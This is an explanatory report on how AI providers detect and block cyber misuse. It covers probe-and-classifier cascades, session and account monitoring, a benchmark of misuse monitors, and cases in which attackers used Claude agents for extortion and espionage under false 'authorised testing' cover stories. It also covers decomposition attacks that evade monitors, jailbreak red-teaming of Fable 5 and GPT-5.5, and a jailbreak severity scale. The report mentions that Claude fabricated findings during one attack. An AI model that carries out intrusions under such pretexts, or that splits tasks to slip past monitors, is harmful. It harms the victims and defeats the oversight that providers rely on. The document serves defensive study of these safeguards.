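Anthropic has published the most about the design of its deployed cyber safeguards. Google has published more detailed experiments on cyber misuse, but less about the safeguards it runs. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now used in public versions of Gemini, but they do not say which of the tested designs Google chose or whether a second classifier follows it.

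OpenAI's December 2025 post on cyber safeguards describes system-wide monitoring but not how the detectors work. The company has disclosed more about its biology safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues note that these begin with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology, followed when needed by a check that uses more compute.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
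| First check | Probe on all traffic | Probes in live Gemini, exact design not given | Topic classifier for biology; none specified in the December post on cyber |
| Second check | Text classifier, combined with the probe | Tested with Gemini models; live use not stated | More expensive classifier for biology; none specified in the December post on cyber |
| Response to a flag | Block, or hand over to Opus 4.8 | Not specified in the probe paper | Block, reroute or escalate for enforcement |

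The three companies' descriptions of these safeguards omit the thresholds of the live cyber detectors, the share of cyber traffic that gets a second check, and the cost of the checks. Anthropic's 5.5% figure and its 0.55 and 0.45 weights come from the weapons classifier on Sonnet 4.5, and the cyber versions may use quite different values.

Companies have good reason to keep thresholds secret, since they could help an attacker. It is harder to see how the overall cost or the share of traffic escalated would help one, and outsiders need these figures to judge whether the cyber cascade costs as little to run as the published research suggests. Companies would also have to update the figures regularly, because a classifier's accuracy can fall without any error message when the traffic changes, as Leong (2026) warns in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*.

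## What can monitoring across sessions and accounts detect?

The probes and classifiers described so far run while the model is still answering, and they mostly examine one conversation at a time. Some misuse is visible only in a longer record, such as everything an agent did over several hours or a group of accounts did over several weeks. Providers therefore also monitor whole accounts and whole sessions, meaning single runs of an agent from start to finish. Much of this monitoring is offline, so it often finds misuse only after the model has helped.

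### One upload, two explanations

Suppose an agent reads the customer records in a company's database, compresses them into one file and uploads it to a server elsewhere. Like the nightly upload program described earlier, this could be a backup or a theft. Which one it is depends on whose credentials the agent used and who controls the server.

The three commands rarely settle either point, but the rest of the record may contain clues:

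| Clue | Fits a backup | Fits a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the password | The user supplied it at the start | The agent found it on another machine |
| Destination | The same storage service as last month | A server that no earlier session mentions |
| Other actions | The agent tests whether the copy can be restored | The agent sorts the records by resale value |
| The account's other sessions | They concern one company | They concern several unrelated companies |

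None of these clues proves wrongdoing. A new administrator's first backup also goes to an unfamiliar server, and an authorized penetration tester may well log in with a password found on another machine. Still, several clues together can justify a human review even when no single command would.

A real theft can be easy to tell apart from a backup when someone reads the whole sequence of steps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one database theft. Claude logged in with stolen credentials, extracted account details and scrambled passwords, created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the results and sorted them by their value to a spy. This took Claude two to six hours and the human operator 5 to 20 minutes.

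However, the attackers' software had divided the campaign into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and the overall plan stayed in that software. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. To detect one, a monitor has to connect the separate tasks.

### How well monitors judge a whole session

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford published a test of how well monitors do this. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, assembled about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work:

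- 1,165 runs in which a user makes a series of small requests. In 582 of them, the requests add up to something harmful.
- 582 versions of the harmful runs with unrelated, harmless requests mixed in.
- 1,644 versions in which the agent refuses partway through.
- 2,828 prompt-injection runs, in which the malicious instruction arrives through a tool. The agent obeys it in about two-thirds of them.

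The team took the requests and attacks from earlier datasets. Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools' outputs, so no real system was involved.

Most earlier tests measured only whether a monitor flagged a harmful run, but this one also measured when. Each harmful run has a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the action that achieves the attacker's goal. In one run, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the victims' passwords, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag from message 25 to message 68 counts as timely, but one at message 71 is too late to prevent the theft.

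Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were general language models with different instructions, and the other three used ready-made safety classifiers. For each message they judged, the language models gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10. For the main comparison, the researchers allowed a monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless runs.

The table shows four configurations that used Gemma 4 as the monitor. AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful run a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

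| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests: AUC | Flagged at all | First flag in the window | Injection: AUC | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's current message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| The whole conversation, for harmful intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
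| Suspicious passages that another prompt has picked out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

A monitor that saw only one message at a time flagged 78% of harmful runs that split a task across requests, so splitting did not hide these tasks very well. Reading the whole conversation cut the share that escaped any flag from 22% to about 5%.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it judges. All the injection runs contain a malicious instruction, including the harmless ones in which the agent refuses to follow it. A monitor that reacts to alarming text can't tell these from the runs in which the agent complies, and its AUC of 0.52 is barely better than guessing. The same model separated the two groups almost perfectly when asked about the agent's actions instead. This favours judging an agent by its commands, whoever the attacker is.

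The timing scores are much worse. On split requests, the best configuration placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful runs, and almost all the badly timed flags came too early. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, many fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came before anything harmful had appeared. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as timely raised the scores of the five configurations they checked by 14 to 27 percentage points.

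How much an early flag matters depends on what the provider does with it. A flag that stops the agent may cut off a user who has not yet broken any rule. If the flag only queues the session for review, an early warning is welcome, and the low timing scores make the problem look worse than it is.

Some runs end with the agent refusing at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong, which is right if the aim is to stop an agent. But a provider looking for malicious customers would probably want to know that someone had asked for help with a theft, even if the model declined.

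The benchmark probably makes monitoring look easier than it is. A single model wrote all the completed runs, and the test does not measure how well monitors work against someone trying to evade them. Language models, not people, marked where harm began in the split-request runs, and two models labelling the same 40 runs chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of them. The researchers also picked the thresholds on the same runs they used for scoring. Fixing the thresholds in advance lowered Gemma's timing scores on split requests by about 12 points on average.

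The 10% limit on false alarms is also high. A service with a million harmless agent runs a day could get up to 100,000 false alarms daily. That might be tolerable if each alarm only triggers another automated check, as in a two-stage cascade, but it would be too many for people to review.

### From sessions to accounts

People can open a new session or account whenever they like, so a provider can't treat each account as a separate person. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop described an extreme case in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Operators whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, though this was not a cyberattack of the kind discussed here.

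Investigators group accounts partly by matching them against threat intelligence, which is information about known attackers, such as internet addresses and domain names they have used. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), public reporting first led the company to a set of accounts that North Koreans were using to hold remote technology jobs under false pretences. Private exchanges with other organisations then led it to more accounts. Anthropic later improved its tools for comparing threat intelligence with activity on its service.

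Threat intelligence can identify malicious accounts before anyone uses them to send a prompt, when a classifier has no text to analyze. In October 2024, a North Korean group that spreads malware through fake job interviews opened four Claude accounts, using infrastructure that Google and a security company had already exposed. Automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending a request.

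Anthropic used Clio, an automated tool that analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy, to find another malware developer. The developer, a Russian speaker, was using Claude to write malware that took screenshots, stole data and posed as well-known applications. Samples of the malware turned up on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. Offline monitoring would have to be very fast to prevent harm in a case like that, but even slower monitoring can stop the developer from coming back for improvements.

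Once investigators have confirmed misuse, they can ban the accounts, warn the victims, and pass technical details to the authorities and other companies. Warnings can be the most valuable step, because a victim may not know that anyone has broken in. Sharing technical details makes it harder for a banned user to move to a competitor. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee by the Frontier Model Forum's director, says that all six of the forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have joined a voluntary agreement to share information on threats.

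Much of this work needs stored conversations, which some customers' contracts don't allow the provider to keep.

### A year of misuse, mapped

Case reports describe unusual attackers, whereas *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched the actions to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK groups specific techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, under 14 broader tactics, such as exfiltration. They recorded 13,873 actions, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

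They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers the user's intent and skill, any links to known attackers, and attempts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35, covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and how easily the user could automate it.
- Impact, worth up to 30, covers the actual or potential consequences.

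Guru and colleagues add the scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, whereas risk formulas often multiply them. Suppose a user with clear criminal intent gets 30 points for threat and 25 for vulnerability, but 0 for impact because nobody has found a victim. Adding gives 55, while multiplying would give a risk of zero even though the user may have finished working malware. The score therefore measures how much attention a case deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

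Most of the banned users wanted help with preparation:

| What users did with Claude's help | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evaded defences in any way | 84.4% |
| Wrote or improved malware | 67.3% |
| Disguised files or code | 64.7% |
| Gathered data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Tampered with security software | 54.9% |
| Moved from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

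Exfiltration made up only 2.8% of the recorded actions, even though more than half of the users sought help with gathering data. One likely reason is that users need the model only while writing a data-stealing program. The finished program can collect and upload files without the model, so the provider sees none of that activity.

Users who turned to Claude during a live intrusion tended to have higher risk scores. The 54 accounts that used Claude while moving between machines averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Packing up collected data, the middle step of the backup example, was three to five times as common among the highest-risk users as in the whole group. Compression can therefore be a useful signal when monitoring also covers the activity that came before it.

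Traditional signs of a dangerous attacker were much less informative. The number of techniques a user tried correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. An espionage group with the maximum risk score of 100 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage after another with little human help, which ATT&CK has no entry for.

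The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous, and the change in techniques fits that view. Records of automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%, while those in the category that includes writing malware fell by 12%. But the team acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also studied only bans for which they had enough detail, and Claude itself graded the users' technical skill. The study is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI-assisted crime is growing, though it is good evidence of what detected attackers ask for.

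Based on these findings, Anthropic also extended its real-time classifiers and probes to cover the techniques associated with high scores, and began work on signals that an agent is carrying out many stages of an attack by itself.

### What caught attackers had already done

#### The 2025 data-extortion campaign

In the summer of 2025, a criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The criminal gave the agent a standing file of instructions with a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Claude Code helped find vulnerable systems, break in, disguise malware, and extract and analyse files. It also worked out how much to demand and wrote ransom notes.

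Anthropic found the campaign through what it calls ad hoc threat hunting, in which investigators look for misuse without waiting for an alarm. By then, the campaign had potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The thief had patients' records, bank details, social security numbers and export-controlled defence documents. Some demands exceeded $500,000, though Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid. It banned the accounts, gave technical details to partners, and began building a classifier for such activity.

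Anyone who read the whole record could have seen most of what the criminal was doing. Asking for a ransom note based on a victim's stolen accounts is hardly a dual-use task. The activity seems to have been missed because no automated system brought the sessions to an investigator in time.

#### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. GTG-1002 is the group with the maximum risk score. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

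The group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At the peak of this activity, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, faster than a person could type. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude collected and compressed tens of thousands of a victim's internal records, and a human directed the final download. Claude sometimes made the attackers' work harder by inventing findings or reporting passwords that did not work.

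Banning the accounts ended the group's access to Claude but did not remove the group from its victims' networks. Anthropic saw signs that the operators had already passed their network access on to other teams. Warning the victims therefore mattered at least as much as banning the accounts.

#### Malware that calls a model

Meserole told the subcommittee that, in autumn 2025, an attacker developed the first known malware that calls general-purpose AI models while it runs to write harmful functions on demand. Such malware doesn't need to contain all its harmful code, so antivirus software that inspects the file has less to find.

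He covers this in a single sentence of his testimony, without naming the malware, explaining how anyone discovered it, or saying whether it harmed a victim, so the testimony shows only that someone has built such a program. If the program relies on a hosted model, each copy must send its requests through somebody's account. A provider that recognises the pattern could close that account and disable the feature on every infected machine at once.

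#### Cases from 2026

A year later, attackers were still making substantial progress before Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and warns that these are its most notable cases, not typical ones.

One case involved GTG-20006, a group whose methods match those of Russian state espionage. Its AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware, and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole mail records from at least eight. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

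Another set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In a separate attack, they copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. A weekly review of stored conversations would probably have come too late to stop the token theft.

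### What the records leave out

The hardest thing to detect is whether a user has permission to do the work. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 both claimed to be doing authorised security work, and a real penetration tester would say the same. A longer record helps when it contains something that contradicts this claim, such as a request for a ransom note, but a spy who only wants to copy files may never ask for anything so revealing.

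A provider can also be wrong about who is using an account. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, from one victim's software suppliers. They then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That traffic would at first have looked to the provider like an ordinary customer's. CyberScoop also reports Anthropic's claim that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, silently forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic can ban a company that forwards requests, but can't easily identify the people who wrote them.

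Much of an attack may happen on machines that the provider can't observe. An agent's record might show only that it ran a program called "sync" and that the program finished without errors. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem by hiding malicious code in tools that agents use, without changing the tools' descriptions or visible results. Existing safeguards that read the descriptions or transcripts did poorly at detecting the code. A small model that read the machine's network traffic did far better, and in the best results wrongly flagged only 0.8% of harmless runs.

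In that study, the agent's user was the victim and would willingly install such a check, but a thief running the agent would not, and the provider cannot force them to. The company whose data is being stolen can monitor its own network and knows which uploads it has approved, so its security team may be better placed than the AI provider to recognise the theft.

Attackers can also move part of the work to another model. In a comment on the ATT&CK study, the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring. If someone plans a theft with one company's model, writes the upload program with another's and sorts the stolen files with a model on a private machine, each company sees only part of the activity. Companies that share threat information could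 in principle combine what they have, but none of them has a record of the work on the private machine.

The known cases include only attackers that somebody detected. Nobody knows how many the monitors miss, so nobody can calculate what share they catch. Some of the known cases were nearly missed. Anthropic needed ad hoc threat hunting to find a Chinese group that had used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese telecoms companies and government databases.

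Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period that its September 2026 report covers, and says those models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harm. The safeguards may be that effective, but Fable 5 was publicly available for little more than two months of that period, and an attack that the monitors missed would also have left the count at zero.

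## How well do the safeguards hold up under testing?

A provider can't count the attacks that its monitors miss in real use, but it can count them in a test because the testers know which requests are harmful. In these tests, called red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to make a model complete tasks that its safeguards should block. The results depend heavily on how much time and access the testers have, and on whether they face the whole system or only one layer of it.

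A task-specific jailbreak gets one harmful task past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for most or all harmful tasks, so whoever has one can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely. Its stated aim for Claude Fable 5 was to make them so slow and costly to find that it could detect and stop an attacker before they used one on a large scale. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

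### The tests on Fable 5 before its launch

For the model's launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic built realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting software flaws, writing ransomware and breaking into a target system. Older Claude models could usually complete these tasks, so a failure by the new model would probably be due to its safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

Anthropic separately tested the safeguards on activity that nobody had tried to disguise. It used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns, so the agent had usually done some work before it was flagged.

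Anthropic then had an AI agent attack the safeguards. The agent, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals, had up to 400 turns per task and could start again after a block. According to SC Media, it succeeded on 5.4% of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8 under that model's default safeguards. Anthropic doesn't consider the successes against Fable 5 a serious weakness because the tasks were mostly simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server. That is reasonable, but for the same reason, the agent's failures are little evidence of how the safeguards would cope with a skilled and complex attack. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the live system on harder tasks.

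An attacker blocked by Fable 5 could still get Opus 4.8, the fallback model, to do many simple tasks.

Outside testers found little that worked, although many of them never attacked Fable 5 itself:

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
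| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | One jailbreak for a Firefox exploit, others for simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Classifiers like Fable 5's, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No jailbreaks |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No tasks completed, but uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single requests answered |
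| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Harmful single answers, and sometimes several steps of an attack |

The bug bounties, which pay people for the jailbreaks they find, were less demanding than they sound. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks at scale, and they couldn't go back a step after being blocked. Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 public attempts took roughly 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each on average, so most were probably quick tries. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), cites more than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing but doesn't mention that most of it was on Opus 4.8.

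10a Labs reported a more encouraging result for malware. The classifiers recognised the overall pattern of an operation, not just risky keywords, once enough pieces of it had appeared together.

### What the UK's testers found

AISI could freely test the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days of work, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. The team could not reliably get the model to complete a whole long task, but was still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

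The safeguards got a perfect score in the unnamed partner's tests, but AISI got past them within hours because its experts developed a new jailbreak. The partner tried only public ones, which a provider can train its classifiers to recognise. A safeguard that stops known methods can therefore still fail against someone who invents their own.

Anthropic hoped its safeguards would resist attack for several days. AISI obtained single answers far sooner than that, but it did not achieve complete attacks, which matter more, in the time available.

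AISI had a clearer success against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that this included agents working over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how effective the final version was because the version it received had a configuration problem.

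AISI had a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 but did not yet have one for Fable 5 at launch. AISI warns against concluding that Fable 5's safeguards are several times stronger than GPT-5.5's. The hours spent on each test do not measure relative strength, because the Fable 5 results were interim and the team had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

Safeguards have become stronger over time. Over several generations of models, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly. That is a real obstacle for a casual user, but not for a criminal group that expects to earn millions. UK government material on AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes two years of tests in which every system was vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

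### OpenAI's tests on Astra

The main jailbreak tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra cover only the model, with the classifiers and other production safeguards switched off. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks, quoted earlier, also measures only the model's own refusals. It probably understates the protection users get in practice, and it doesn't measure how well the classifiers work.

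OpenAI built its fixed set of test prompts using AI attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, and it says it therefore expects those models to score lower. If GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% comes from the same kind of prompts, part of Astra's improvement over that score reflects how OpenAI chose them. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in each test from an attacker it had not used in training. Astra still refused at high rates.

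A second OpenAI test more closely imitates a determined attacker, who can read Astra's answers, change approach and try again. Astra passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in every attempt, which is much harder than doing well on average. If a model resists each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it resists all n of them with probability pⁿ. If p is 91.5%, the chance of resisting ten attempts is only about 41%. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent, and a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist the next. Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well.

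OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI also believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in. Nobody can rerun the incident with those safeguards on, so this remains the company's judgement.

Outsiders can check some of these results more easily than others. Anthropic and OpenAI ran the automated attacks on their own models and reported the results. Independent firms did much of the other testing on Fable 5, but Anthropic published their findings and had pointed most of the firms to example tasks. AISI's findings on Fable 5 also appear in Anthropic's system card, but they are more convincing than a company summary would be because they are in the institute's own words and are the least flattering in the card.

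### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its launch because of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly took the finding to Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also talked to US officials about concerns that had more to do with frontier models in general than with Anthropic.

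On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

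According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. The non-profit Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the best case for such a concern. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, posed too great a cyber risk for public release. Fable 5 was therefore safe to release only if its safeguards held. If people could easily get past them, the newsletter argues, the risk could be large enough that it would justify government intervention in any other technology.

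This case is stronger because an official who read Amazon's findings in June could not know whether the technique would work only on simple flaws or also on much harder ones. AISI's experts had already got further than single answers in their own tests. Waiting for a full investigation would have left the model available to anyone in the meantime.

Anthropic disputed the order. It described the finding as a narrow jailbreak and said the government had supplied only verbal evidence of it. It also said that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no provider can offer perfect resistance to jailbreaks, so a rule that recalls a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models,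 but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The Pentagon had already named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and senior officials had clashed with its leaders in public. This history makes the government's motives harder to judge, but it doesn't weaken Amazon's finding.

### What weaker models could do

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and repeated the tests on other models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing new.

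This is a strong answer to how much harm those particular outputs could do, but it addresses the government's worry less well, because a technique shown to work on an easy flaw might also work on a hard one. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models, and calls the behaviour a borderline case in which Fable 5 did only routine defensive work. The claim would be more convincing if an outside tester had published an attempt to push the technique further.

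Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions only the vulnerabilities, while its post of 30 June also acknowledges the exploit code. The difference matters because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The code may have been harmless, given that even Haiku could write it, but producing it was still a safeguard failure under the company's own rules.

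The government had reason to ask whether the safeguards were failing more widely, and Anthropic had good evidence that this failure had done little damage. Suspending every user was a heavy response given what the tests eventually showed, but nobody had run those tests when the order arrived.

### The new classifier and the return on 1 July

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for blocking the behaviour described in Amazon's report. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

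Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may provide information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. This shows that a hosted provider can fix a known vulnerability within weeks. The fix also protects against the many people who would only copy a published method.

The figure measures performance on behaviour that Anthropic trained the classifier on, so it doesn't show that Fable 5 blocks 99% of all attacks. Any competent classifier should do well on a method its developers target, and a different technique might get through far more often. Anthropic also hasn't said how many cases it tried or how much they varied, so it's hard to tell whether the rate would hold up against someone who kept adjusting the method.

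An attacker needs only one useful answer, so persistence matters even when safeguards block 99% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. In practice the attempts would resemble each other, so their outcomes would not be independent, and offline monitoring should flag an account with a hundred blocked requests. A block rate for single attempts doesn't account for persistence or monitoring.

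The figure may also overstate the classifier's practical effect. Anthropic had just found that the fallback model, Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so some users blocked by the new classifier will still get much the same help from that model. If Anthropic is right that the original outputs were harmless, this does no damage, but it also means the new classifier did little to reduce danger. The change also led to more blocks on ordinary programming work.

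The main outside endorsement of the safeguards comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, the department that imposed the controls. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is surprising, since the old safeguards had prompted the order. The public has only Anthropic's summary of the finding. A published evaluation could show what CAISI tried and how the two versions differed, but the Center for AI Safety notes that administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

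### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The dispute had shown that companies and governments had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, so one side could call a finding a national-security risk and the other a minor flaw. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI has also said it is working with others in the industry on a common rating system.

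The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique in the first place.

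The sum of the scores determines one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level but not lower it. They can raise it, for instance, if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak has exposed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

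The capability gain axis measures marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious because it would have given attackers a powerful and unknown way into other people's systems. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, its output is essentially the same, but the level drops to CJS-0. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero.

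The scale would probably support Anthropic if it were applied to Amazon's report. If eight other models can produce the same exploit demonstration, the capability gain is at or near zero. Anthropic drafted the scale while it was settling this argument, and the most important rule is the one it had relied on in its defence. That doesn't make the rule wrong, because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that provides what a free scanner would, and a company with hundreds of reports to sort needs some way to rank such reports last.

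The Amazon case also shows a weakness in the rule. Researchers often demonstrate a new technique on an easy example, partly because it is safer. If assessors score only that example, they may give the technique a zero and never assess its breadth. They would need to try it on harder tasks first, and the result would then depend on how much effort they put in.

Because the baseline moves, a given jailbreak's score falls as other models improve, even if nobody has strengthened any safeguards. The lower score correctly measures what one model adds, but attackers may be growing more capable at the same time. A series of low scores would then mean that no single jailbreak made much difference, not that attacks had become harder.

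In June, Anthropic claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, the system card for Fable 5.1 reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. If "critical" has the same meaning as in the draft, the September claim could be true even if someone had found a high-severity jailbreak, or a universal one that is hard to find and use. It doesn't imply that anyone has found either.

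## What do false alarms cost defenders?

A safeguard can also fail by blocking honest work. Even an accurate one will do this often, because honest users vastly outnumber attackers.

### Why most blocked requests can be honest

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them malicious, and has to choose between two settings for its classifier. The strict setting catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate ones. The lenient setting catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.05%.

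| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 95 | 80 |
| Malicious requests missed | 5 | 20 |
| Honest requests blocked | About 5,000 | About 500 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 14% |

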